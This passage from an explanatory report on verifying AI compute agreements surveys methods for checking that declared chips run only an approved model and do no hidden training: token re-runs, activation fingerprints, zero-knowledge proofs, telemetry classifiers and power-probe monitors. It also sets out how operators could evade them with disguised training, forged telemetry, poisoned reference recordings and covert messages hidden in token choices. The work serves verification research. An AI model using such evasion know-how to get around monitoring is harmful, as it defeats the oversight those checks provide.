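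Cankaya's more basic objection to allowing for differences is that whenever two tokens are almost tied, the company could choose either one and blame rounding. A long series of such choices could carry a hidden message out of the data center inside ordinary replies. Statistical tests can limit how much information leaves this way but can't stop it, whereas an exact re-run would leave the company no choice between tokens.

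Amodo's pilot on a rack of H200 chips uses DiFR for its re-runs, but Amodo's description gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The pilot could show whether the method still works when the verifier has to match seeds and batches to intercepted traffic from many users at once. The experiments above did not involve this matching.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

Tokens are coarse evidence, because two slightly different calculations usually lead to the same token. A verifier can learn more from each token if the operator also records some of the numbers inside the model. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 such numbers per token. For the larger 70-billion-weight version, storing all the last layer's numbers for 100,000 conversations of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes, according to *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025).

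TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, keeps only the 128 largest numbers from every 32nd token, because rounding affects large numbers less. When they repeated calculations with Llama 3.1 8B, the exponents (which give a number's approximate size) matched for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest numbers but only 91.5 percent of all 4,096. TOPLOC then finds a polynomial that passes through 128 points representing the numbers and their positions, and stores its coefficients, which takes 2 bytes per point instead of 6. Each fingerprint occupies 258 bytes, so the 100,000 conversations would need about 3.3 gigabytes.

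The verifier runs the model on the same text, finds its own 128 largest numbers and compares them with the fingerprint. For bf16, it rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. Ong and colleagues report that this distinguished models, prompts and number formats without error. But they chose the limits after looking at the errors in their own experiments, so the method may do worse elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's fixed limits fail to detect small changes such as quantization, but that a classifier they trained on TOPLOC's fingerprints detected 4-bit weights after a few tokens.

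Karvonen and colleagues' own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses thousands of internal numbers into a few by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know. The verifier does the same and measures the distance between the two results. With only two tokens, this separated 4-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly. It also needs less storage than TOPLOC. To detect the 8-bit change in the table with similar accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.3 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.6. With Qwen3-30B-A3B running on different chips from the verifier's, Activation-DiFR needed about 7 bytes per token and TOPLOC about 32.

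*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar comparison to separate blocks of the calculation. The operator records and hashes the numbers at the boundaries between blocks, and the client re-runs chosen blocks in a trusted execution environment. The hashes reveal any changes to the records, and a numerical tolerance allows for rounding. The client can check any block without re-running the others.

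Fingerprints show that the approved model processed a piece of text, but not that it wrote it. In the case of the 10,000 chips, the company could generate its replies with a forbidden model and then run them through the approved one to get valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a cloud company trying to save money would gain nothing by this, because it would still have to pay for running the full model. But a company that wants to use a forbidden model would still have a reason to do it, and the extra pass takes less compute than writing the reply did. The rival government would therefore also need to check how the tokens were chosen, using a method such as Token-DiFR.

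All of the methods so far require somebody to run the full model again. SVIP, which Ong and colleagues describe, instead uses a separate proxy model trained to turn the last layer's numbers into a fingerprint linked to the prompt. The verifier needs the proxy and a secret. The secret changes regularly, which is supposed to stop the operator from learning to imitate the fingerprints, but Ong and colleagues warn that an operator could obtain it by becoming a customer. A trusted third party also has to keep retraining the proxy, and two rival governments would have trouble agreeing on who that should be.

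### Tests that use only the replies

Karvonen and colleagues discuss two ways a verifier without seeds or fingerprints can still test whether a service's replies look like the approved model's. Model equality testing compares a collection of the service's replies with replies from a trusted copy. The rank-based uniformity test typically generates 100 replies from the trusted copy for each prompt and checks where the service's reply ranks among them by probability. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly if the models are the same.

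These tests need the least cooperation, but they also give an operator the most room to cheat, because many different replies are statistically acceptable. The rank-based test couldn't reliably distinguish 8-bit weights from the original ones. A simpler measure, the average probability that the trusted copy assigns to the service's tokens, needed about five to ten times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantization. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted one setting of the altered model to disguise it, this measure did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

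| Method | What the operator stores besides the reply | What the verifier must hold | Work for the verifier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-run | Seed, settings, batch sizes and a hash | Weights, software, and matching chips or an emulator | Repeats every step | A missing detail causes a mismatch |
| Token-DiFR | Seed | Weights and the procedure for choosing tokens | One pass over each reply | Needs hundreds or thousands of tokens |
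| Activation-DiFR | Less than 1 to about 30 bytes per token | Weights and the random matrix | One pass over each reply | Doesn't show which model wrote the reply |
| TOPLOC | About 8 bytes per token | Weights | One pass over each reply | As above, and fixed limits may miss small changes |
| SVIP | A fingerprint | Proxy model and a secret | Runs the proxy | Needs a trusted third party |
| Tests of replies alone | Nothing | A trusted copy of the model | Up to 100 new replies per prompt | Easier to fool |

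### Proofs that need no re-run

A zero-knowledge proof would let the company show that the approved model produced a reply, and no one would have to run the model again or see its weights. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it.

Suppose the company multiplies two small matrices. One has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the other has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5), and the company says the product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). To check this, the government picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying the second matrix by these numbers gives 2 and 11, and multiplying the first matrix by that result gives 24 and 50. The company's product, multiplied by 1 and 2, also gives 24 and 50. If the company had changed the 20 to 21, the last number would have been 52 instead of 50. With matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, this check takes about 1,400 times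 fewer multiplications than recalculating the product. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate checks of this kind, along with cryptography that hides the matrices.

The company must do a great deal of extra work to produce the proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights, using a 2024 system called zkLLM, after 986 seconds preparing commitments. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days to prove. They also cite about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-weight model with a system from 2025. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time needed to check the proof, which seems to be a mistake, since these proofs are meant to be quick to check.

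Anthropic's FlashProve has greatly reduced the computing needed to prove a reply. At 72 times the computing of ordinary serving, the company would still need the equivalent of 720,000 chips to prove every reply that its 10,000 chips can produce. Proving one reply in a thousand would add only about 7 percent. But if the government chose those replies afterwards, the company would have to reproduce each one exactly to prove it, and Cankaya notes that such proofs require deterministic calculations. Ong and colleagues add that most earlier systems had to translate the model into a restricted form of arithmetic, which made its answers worse and ruled out the fastest serving software. MIRI's design keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative to the sealed environment if they mature.

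### What a matching reply leaves open

Neither a re-run nor a proof supports the company's second claim, that its chips do no training. If the company used 5,000 chips to answer all its users and trained a new model on the other 5,000, every reply in the government's sample would still match.

A single chip could also serve users and train a new model at the same time, because decode leaves its arithmetic units partly idle. Users might wait slightly longer, but they would get the same replies. Cankaya's method can detect an extra request in the same batch because the request may alter the rounding, but it would miss a separate training job, which would leave the rounding unchanged.

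A match also doesn't show where a reply came from. Rounding errors can help identify the type of chip, but two chips of the same type give identical results. The company could produce its replies on H100s in a secret data center and use its declared H100s for training, and the re-run would still match.

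## Detecting training from a chip's own telemetry

Re-running replies can't reveal a second job on the same chips, but the chips' telemetry might. Telemetry is a chip's readings of its own power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities, which data centers already use to spot faulty hardware. A classifier, a program that learns categories from labeled examples, could use these readings to distinguish training from everything else. It doesn't need the code, data or weights, so the company with the 10,000 chips would have to reveal much less than in a re-run.

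### What training does to the readings

Training a model on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the forward pass alone, because training adds a backward pass, and the extra arithmetic uses more energy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that an operator can shift this extra energy use around or reduce it by training less, but can't train a model without it.

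Telemetry doesn't show how much text a chip has processed. A chip that trains on one million tokens may use about as much energy as one that runs three million through a forward pass. Prefill can also match training in the number of operations per byte fetched from memory, so that ratio isn't decisive. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations that involved no training on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training.

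Patterns over time are more useful. Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update, and each stage puts a different load on the chip. Suppose a training chip's power readings, taken once a second, repeat the sequence 600, 600, 600, 600 and 350 watts. A second chip, serving users, gives the same readings in an irregular order. Both average 550 watts, but only the first chip's readings always match those from five seconds earlier. At that rate, readings can directly show only cycles of two seconds or more. For faster training steps, the classifier needs other signs, such as how steady the power is.

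Training also takes more memory than inference. A model with 1 billion weights at two bytes each needs 2 gigabytes to store them. Training it with Adam takes another 2 gigabytes for the gradients and typically 8 for Adam's running averages. The chip also has to keep each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them. But an inference server can fill just as much memory with its users' conversations, so the total is again not a reliable sign of training. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also measure how fast memory use grows, when it levels off, and whether it changes with power use.

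### A job for cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed that cloud companies classify their customers' work. A company would list the hardware it offers that could train a leading model efficiently, record known workloads on that hardware, and use the recordings to set thresholds or train a classifier. It would then check the identity of anyone who wanted the hardware, ask what they planned to do with it, and compare their answer with the classifier's result. If the classifier was unsure, the company would investigate.

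In six interviews, cloud companies told Heim and colleagues that they already often collect such readings to improve their services. They also bill customers by how many chips they use and for how many hours. These records are hard for customers to falsify, and they can be used to calculate the maximum size of a training run.

Classifiers trained on recordings from an MIT computing cluster had identified, with 95 percent accuracy, which of ten model architectures an AI workload used. Heim and colleagues doubted this accuracy would carry over to a commercial data center, because researchers had mostly run the recorded workloads themselves, on only a few hardware setups. They also thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

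They expected disguised training to be harder to detect but less efficient for the customer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists classification that works despite such disguises as an unsolved problem, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still treats it as an open research question.

The proposal depends on a cloud company that is independent of its customer. The company with the 10,000 chips runs its own data center, so it would be classifying its own work. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for such cases.

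### 1,404 recorded runs

Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari, of the University of Virginia, tested whether a classifier could withstand disguises. They used nine counters that NVIDIA's management software, NVML, provides on every recent NVIDIA chip:

- how busy the processor is, and how busy the memory is
- how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
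- data sent and data received over PCIe, the connection to the rest of the server

Reading this telemetry once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip. A more detailed profiling tool, which another research group used to identify inference workloads, increases running time by 1,200 to 5,300 percent.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

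The recordings were cut into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and each window was summarized by 166 numbers, including averages, variability and measures of repetition. The classifier is a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to these numbers, and their combined results give a probability that the window contains training.

The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy, so the classifier could raise an alarm quickly. But with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, checking every 30 seconds would produce about 88 false alarms a day per chip.

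Whoever uses the classifier can choose, without retraining it, how high the probability must be to trigger an alarm. Suppose a day's sample contains 1,000 windows of permitted work and ten of hidden training. With a threshold of 0.3, the classifier might flag nine of the ten training windows and 60 of the others. With a threshold of 0.8, it might flag only four training windows and five others. A regulator searching for secret training would prefer the lower threshold and investigate all 69 alarms. A cloud company, which could lose customers by accusing them wrongly, would prefer the higher one.

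In another test, Rahman and Tajdari held out each of nine chip models in turn, each time training the classifier on data from the other eight. It scored 100 percent on eight of the held-out models and 99.8 percent on the B200 (99.4 percent in the paper's text, which conflicts with its table). These figures apparently cover only undisguised work. They suggest that a verifier wouldn't need new recordings for every new NVIDIA chip, as long as the existing recordings came from a variety of chips. Classifiers trained on a single consumer chip often scored below 50 percent on data center chips. However, many of the programs ran on several chip models, so the classifier trained on eight models was often tested on programs it had already seen running on other chips.

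The recordings also leave out work that matters in the company's case. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test servers handling many users at once, which is what the 10,000 chips are supposed to be doing. The false-alarm rate on such servers could be higher or lower than 3.06 percent. They also don't list reinforcement learning, one of the harder kinds of training to recognize, among their ordinary training runs.

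The classifier would also need regular updates. Heim and colleagues expect typical patterns to change with new algorithms and hardware, and Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike. Under a treaty, both governments would have to agree on each update.

### Holding back one kind of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari got the 98.2 percent figure by dividing the runs into five groups, training the classifier on four and testing it on the fifth, then repeating this for each group. All windows from one run stayed in the same group, but the training data could include another run of the same program with the same disguise. The classifier could therefore do well by learning to recognize particular programs, whereas a cheating operator wouldn't supply examples of its disguise in advance.

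To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, the researchers sorted the disguises into 20 families. They left one family out of the training data, tested the classifier on it, and repeated this for each of the others. The classifier detected all of a family's runs when the training data included examples of that family, but between 43 and 100 percent, depending on the family, when it did not.

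| What was new to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Other runs, with no kind of work or disguise deliberately left out | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms |
| An undisguised workload | 97.6% accuracy on average |
| A chip model | 99.8–100% accuracy |
| A family of disguises, for the 18 devised without access to the classifier | 95.2% detected on average; 59.1% for the hardest |
| A family of disguises, for all 20 | 92.2% detected on average |
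| Disguised full fine-tuning, devised with access to an earlier classifier | 87.4% detected |
| Disguised LoRA training, devised with access to an earlier classifier | 42.6% detected |

The averages weight every family equally, but an operator would try to pick the disguise most likely to work. The lowest rates therefore matter more to a verifier than the averages.

Disguises for training on several chips at once were the least successful. The classifier detected 99.6 to 100 percent of them, even when it had no examples of the family. This is encouraging because no one can train a leading model on a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari partly attribute the result to patterns in NVLink traffic, but none of the nine counters measures NVLink, so the classifier can only have detected indirect effects. Their largest setup was one server with eight chips, and the patterns may be different when thousands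 of chips train together.

Even when a disguise was left out of the training data, the classifier had probably learned from similar ones, because the same research team devised all 20 families using PyTorch. A state could hire engineers to write their own low-level code for the chips, which Rahman and Tajdari didn't test. They also don't give separate false-alarm rates for the tests on disguises. All the disguised runs were training, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. Kimpson fits a detector to the chip's supply current during permitted work alone, so it needs no examples of disguise.

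### When the operator knows the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari worked in five rounds, devising new disguises in each and then retraining the classifier on them. They designed disguises for the fifth round using the inner workings of the fourth round's classifier, whose detection rate fell to as low as 6 percent. The 87.4 and 42.6 percent in the table come from the retrained classifier, which was trained on other disguises from the fifth round.

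They call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. A LessWrong post, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues that the scenario would be normal between rival states, because both sides would insist on inspecting a classifier before relying on it.

This objection is convincing for a treaty. Even the 43 percent figure looks optimistic, because it applies to an operator who has studied an older version of the classifier, and the company's government would know the current one. The 6 percent figure is probably a better guide to the worst case. The post suggests publishing the method but keeping the times and samples of each check secret, which would make it harder for an operator to prepare for a particular check.

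Disguising training also makes it less efficient. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the loss of efficiency would be prohibitive for the largest models, but they leave it to future work to measure the loss from evading a known classifier. If a disguise made training ten times slower, a run of 10²⁶ operations on the company's 10,000 chips would take nearly eight years instead of 290 days, which would probably defeat its purpose. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take a month instead of three days, which a government might accept. As *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* points out, this kind of penalty deters people who want to make money more than it deters those who can pay and wait.

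### Readings that the operator can't alter

All these results assume the readings are genuine. That assumption is often reasonable for cloud customers, because the cloud company collects the readings with software the customer can't change. The exception is a customer who rents a whole server and controls all the software on it.

An operator with its own data center also controls the software that reads the counters. It could send the verifier invented numbers, or readings from an earlier day of permitted work. NVIDIA's current software doesn't prevent this. Its chips can sign reports about their firmware, but *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* notes that telemetry has no comparable protection as it leaves the chip.

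Rahman and Tajdari would need three additions to the hardware and firmware before they could rely on the classifier. The monitoring program must get its readings by a route the operator can't interfere with. The chip must sign the readings together with a nonce, so the operator can't substitute another chip's readings or reuse old ones. Secure boot and attestation must also cover the monitoring program, because an operator could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference.

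The amount of data wouldn't be an obstacle. Nine readings a second at four bytes each come to about 3 megabytes a day per chip, or 31 gigabytes a day for the company's 10,000 chips. A log of every operation would be hundreds of times larger. Each chip could also run the classifier itself and send only a signed result, as in the local checks described earlier.

A separate meter could expose crude forgeries. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer with one NVIDIA chip into a power meter and compared the two sets of readings over 49 runs. For ordinary work, the relationship was roughly

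wall power = 0.97 × reported chip power + 76 watts.

If the chip reports 300 watts, the meter should show about 367. The typical error was 38 watts, so a small misreport would go unnoticed. The meter also picked up power use that the chip's telemetry missed. Several of the disguises made the computer's ordinary processor work hard, so the parts other than the AI chip used 180 to 230 watts instead of the usual 68 to 80. Kimpson replaces the chip's own readings with external measurements, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) does the same with an H200.

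### Timing the chip's answers

A verifier can learn something about a chip's activity without trusting the chip or the server. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send the chip a puzzle and time its answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with other work.

One kind of puzzle uses large matrix multiplications, so it competes with AI work for the same circuits. An otherwise idle H100 took an average of 2.26 seconds to solve one. The average rose to 3.00 seconds when the chip was also running a language model with about 1 billion weights, and to 4.69 seconds with a compressed 72-billion-weight model.

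Another puzzle requires the chip to try random inputs until one gives a suitable hash. An older chip, the T4, took 19 seconds on average when otherwise idle and 52 seconds while running a model with 7 billion weights. The number of tries needed varies by chance, so the time for a single answer is unreliable. An idle T4 would take more than 40 seconds for about one answer in eight. Averaging the times for 100 answers would remove most of this uncertainty but would take about half an hour.

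A third puzzle is a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. On an idle chip, its running time varies by less than 1 percent. But the delay caused by other work didn't reflect a model's size. On the T4, a model occupying 12 gigabytes slowed the answer less than one occupying 2 gigabytes.

In the fourth test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, it then requests a hash that the chip can calculate quickly only if the data are still there. When Monfared and colleagues moved the data to the server's main memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, a difference they could still detect over a remote connection. Their chip had 96 gigabytes of memory, so a model that needed 48 gigabytes couldn't fit beside the test data and caused a visible delay, but smaller models did fit and caused no visible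 delay.

A verifier could fill part of the spare memory on the company's chips with random data to leave less room for hidden training, but the company would then have less room for its users' conversations. The memory test hardly slows permitted work, but running the other puzzles all the time slows it noticeably and uses more power.

Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a way to detect training, but Monfared and colleagues tested their puzzles only alongside inference. A slow answer shows only that a chip is busy, which is expected when the company's chips are serving users. The puzzles would be more informative about chips that the company has declared idle. Even then, a verifier couldn't yet know how often the puzzles would give the wrong answer, because Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and measured no error rates.

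## Detecting training from electrical measurements outside the chip

The rival government can also measure the electricity going into the company's chips with its own probe. A probe provides only one kind of reading, whereas telemetry provides many, but the company can't alter the probe's reading without changing the chip's work. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* therefore recommends a probe as an extra layer of security. Like the separate power meter described earlier, a probe could also expose false telemetry.

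A sensor outside the chip requires more access than a report does. Somebody has to install it on the operator's premises and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

### A probe on one chip's power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cable of an H200 in Amodo's test facility. They measured the signal about ten million times a second in five-second recordings. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 conditions that involved no AI, such as sorting data or sitting idle. They made ten recordings of each model doing each task and ten of each non-AI condition.

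Gargiulo and Kulp summarized each recording with 30 numbers, most of which describe how the signal's strength divides among frequencies. One random forest classified the work as AI or not, and another classified AI work as training or inference. Together they correctly labeled 97 percent of recordings for models that were not in the forests' training data, compared with 55 percent for always answering "training."

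The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update. The forward and backward passes keep a chip's arithmetic units busy, but the update does little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. The chip spends most of the update waiting for data, so the current's fluctuations briefly weaken. Nearly all of the signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second. Taking only about 38,000 readings a second lowered the accuracy only to 95 percent, so a verifier wouldn't need an especially fast instrument.

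The inference recordings contain only forward passes like those in prefill, the part of inference that most resembles training. But the company's chips spend much of their time on decode, and the classifier had no examples of it.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. The detection ranges in the table reflect the uncertainty from testing 17 models, and the figures for lost speed come from measurements on four of those models.

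| Disguise | Detected after learning from ordinary recordings only | Detected after also learning from the other three disguises | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| B | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| C | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Disguised LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Disguised LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

The classifier's 30 numbers describe the whole five seconds, so an event as short as the optimizer update hardly affects them. The added rule looks for the update directly by searching for a brief dip in the signal. If the dip is deep enough and has the right mix of frequencies, the rule changes the label from inference to training. Gargiulo and Kulp set the required depth so that none of the ordinary inference or non-AI recordings triggered the rule. When they set it using some of these recordings and tested it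 on others, the rule added some false alarms. They also wrote the rule to catch a disguise that the classifier had missed, so its success is weak evidence that it would catch a disguise designed to defeat it.

Losing 28 to 69 percent of training speed makes a run take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. If the same slowdown applied to the company's 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take between four and ten days instead of three. A government could easily accept that delay. Disguised LoRA would be less useful to a government because LoRA can't create a new model from scratch.

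Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results of 48 to 88 percent with the 43 percent that Rahman and Tajdari reported for disguised LoRA using the chip's own telemetry. They suggest that faster measurements make training harder to disguise. The comparison puts telemetry at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Rahman and Tajdari designed their disguise with access to an earlier version of their classifier.

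### Checking for the declared work instead of for training

Kimpson later rebuilt both versions of this classifier from the published data and tested them on new recordings from an H200. The version trained only on ordinary recordings completely missed one hidden training run. The version also trained on disguises detected that run, but it labeled every window of permitted prefill as training. Differences between the two measurement setups may explain part of this. Even so, a verifier using either version would not have known in advance how it would fail.

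Scher and Thiergart had expected such classifiers to be easy to fool. They thought an operator might make training look like inference by slowing it by 20 percent, which a state could accept. They proposed giving inspectors temporary access to the code to confirm that the chips were doing approved work. The inspectors would record the chips' power use during that time. Afterwards they would need only the power readings, which should stay close to this baseline.

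Kimpson calls this the signature check and tested it on 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200. The declared work was prefill and decode with a language model of 168 million weights, plus idle time. The detector learned only from recordings of this work, which are called the reference.

It divides the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers similar to those Gargiulo and Kulp used. An isolation forest then scores how unusual each window is by cutting the data at random and counting the cuts needed to separate that window from the rest. Suppose five windows have the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 40 on one measure. A random cut between 10 and 40 has a 90 percent chance of landing between 13 and 40, which separates the window with the value 40. Separating the window with the value 11 takes at least two cuts. The fewer cuts a window needs, averaged over 500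 sets of random cuts, the higher its score.

Kimpson set the threshold for suspicious scores at 0.629. This is the 95th percentile of the scores from 340 windows of declared work recorded on a different day, so 17 of those windows (5 percent) score above it.

The monitor scores a new five-second window every second. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows are above the threshold and ends after five in a row are below it. If each window had an independent 5 percent chance of a false flag, about one in 860 groups of five would have three or more false flags. But neighboring windows share four of their five seconds, so false flags tend to cluster, and the rule prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the windows were independent.

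Kimpson ran the monitor on a day of recordings that included training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes hidden in declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full. This count slightly overstates the monitor's performance, because 47 of the episodes began while an alarm was already on. The median delay between the start of training and a new alarm was 3.0 seconds. A classifier that had learned from labeled examples of training on the same chip also detected all 188 episodes.

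The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time, and the false alarm came from an idle period. The 28 minutes of inference were all decode. They produced no false alarms, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of about six an hour per chip, which would be unmanageable with 10,000 chips.

The margin between permitted and forbidden work was also narrow. Windows from the hidden run most similar to declared work scored at least 0.658, and Kimpson estimates that a different sample of the calibration recordings could have raised the threshold to 0.641.

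An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor reacted just as strongly to ordinary scientific computing as to hidden training, and it flagged a run that performed every training step but discarded the results. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

### Clean recordings and known training

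The signature check's reliability depends on its reference. When Kimpson built the reference only from recordings of decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice this mistake quickly, because the alarms would occur during work they knew was permitted.

Another mistake came with no such warning. Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to train the detector but included it in the recordings used to set the threshold. Because the detector had no examples of idle time, it gave idle time high scores, which raised the threshold to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

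A cheating operator could produce the same failure by training a model while the inspectors make their recordings. Because the threshold is the 95th percentile, it rises into the range of scores that training produces when only about 5 percent of the windows used to set it contain training. After Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340, the monitor no longer detected the hidden run that was hardest to recognize. Inspectors therefore have to be sure that nothing else is running while they record. Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty when they compare a warhead with a reference object, because they first have to establish that the reference object is a real warhead.

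If a monitor raises no alarm, the operator may be complying or the monitor may be broken. The verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off, which is called a positive control. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all the known training, while the one with the threshold of 0.786 flagged 0.17 percent of it.

A positive control, which tests the monitor on known training, can also give false reassurance. With the 18 windows of training in the reference, the monitor missed the hidden run but still flagged more than 99 percent of openly run training, which differs so much from declared work that it scored above even the raised threshold. The known training therefore has to be about as hard to recognize as the hidden training the verifier is worried about. This means the verifier needs examples of disguised training to test the detector, even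 though the detector doesn't need them to learn from.

Good recordings also take time to collect. A short reference from a single day flagged 29 percent of decode windows from other days, so inspectors would have to return for several sessions. In the company's case, they would also have to record a much larger model spread over eight chips, under light and heavy demand. Kimpson didn't test how the number of recordings needed grows with the variety of permitted work. The experiment also left out disguised LoRA, which was the hardest case for both earlier classifiers.

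### The rhythm of a whole facility

Installing and guarding 10,000 probes would take a lot of work. A meter on the data center's power supply needs much less access, and large training runs are easy to see there because thousands of chips work in step. The chips draw much more power during the forward and backward passes than while they exchange gradients. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a design for smoothing these swings, a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80 to 95 percent within a fraction of a second at the end of a training step. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows a similar pattern in measurements from eight servers training a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Power dropped at regular intervals across all eight.

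In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a detector for this rhythm, which they expect to repeat about once a second. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they used simulated ones. For training, they used a model of power use from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of effects on the power grid that based the model on published measurements. For inference, they had to write their own model, in which power fluctuates strongly but without a regular rhythm.

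The rhythm of real training drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and overheating or a congested network can slow a chip for minutes or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar for following a drifting tone. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and scores each frequency by how far it stands out from the others in the same frame. Then it looks for the path through the frames with the highest total score, subtracting 1 for each move to a neighboring frequency.

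A small example with three frames and three frequencies shows how this works:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The best path starts at the middle frequency and moves to the high one. Its total is 2.0 + 2.1 + 1.9 − 1 = 5.0, or about 1.7 per frame. Staying at the high frequency would give 4.1. During inference, the strong frequencies are scattered, so any path has to pass through weak frequencies or make many moves, which lower its score. One simulated recording of inference scored 0.73 per frame, below the threshold of about 0.91.

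Kimpson and colleagues set this threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1 percent of five-minute recordings without a large training run. The tracker detected between 96 and 100 percent of undisguised training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 percent of those with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would hide a one-second rhythm, because every reading would cover a full cycle of high and low power. A data center's existing equipment may be too slow, so a verifier would probably have to install a faster meter. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), a company's account of managing its own cluster, describes a system that records each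 device's power once a second.

### What hiding from the meter costs

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise across 46 settings, assuming the operator knows the detector and its threshold. At 43 of these settings, the tracker still detected at least 95 percent of runs within five minutes. Most of the disguises whose effect on training speed they could measure slowed training. Only one kind hid most runs. Its two forms hid 55 and 73 percent of five-minute recordings without reducing the number of tokens the chips processed per second.

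The disguise also makes the model learn less from each token. Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights both normally and in disguise. To reach the same loss as normal training, one form of the disguise needed 93 percent more computing and the other needed 267 percent more. Adjusting the training settings reduced the 93 percent increase to 81 percent. Nobody knows whether the increases would be similar for a model thousands of times larger.

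If they were, a run of 10²⁴ operations on the company's chips would take six to eleven days instead of three, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take a year and a half to almost three years instead of 290 days. As with disguises against telemetry, the delay would hinder the training of a leading model much more than a run just above a low threshold such as MIRI's.

A verifier can also combine evidence over a longer period. Kimpson and colleagues give each five-minute recording a value *p*, which is roughly the share of honest recordings that score at least as high. They convert it to

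*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

and multiply these numbers together as the day goes on. An alarm starts when the product exceeds 1,000. A recording with a *p* of 0.01 has an *e* of 5, and five of these in a row give 3,125, enough for an alarm. A more ordinary recording with a *p* of 0.5 has an *e* of 0.7 and lowers the product. If the facility is honest and its recordings are independent of each other, *e* averages no more than 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000.

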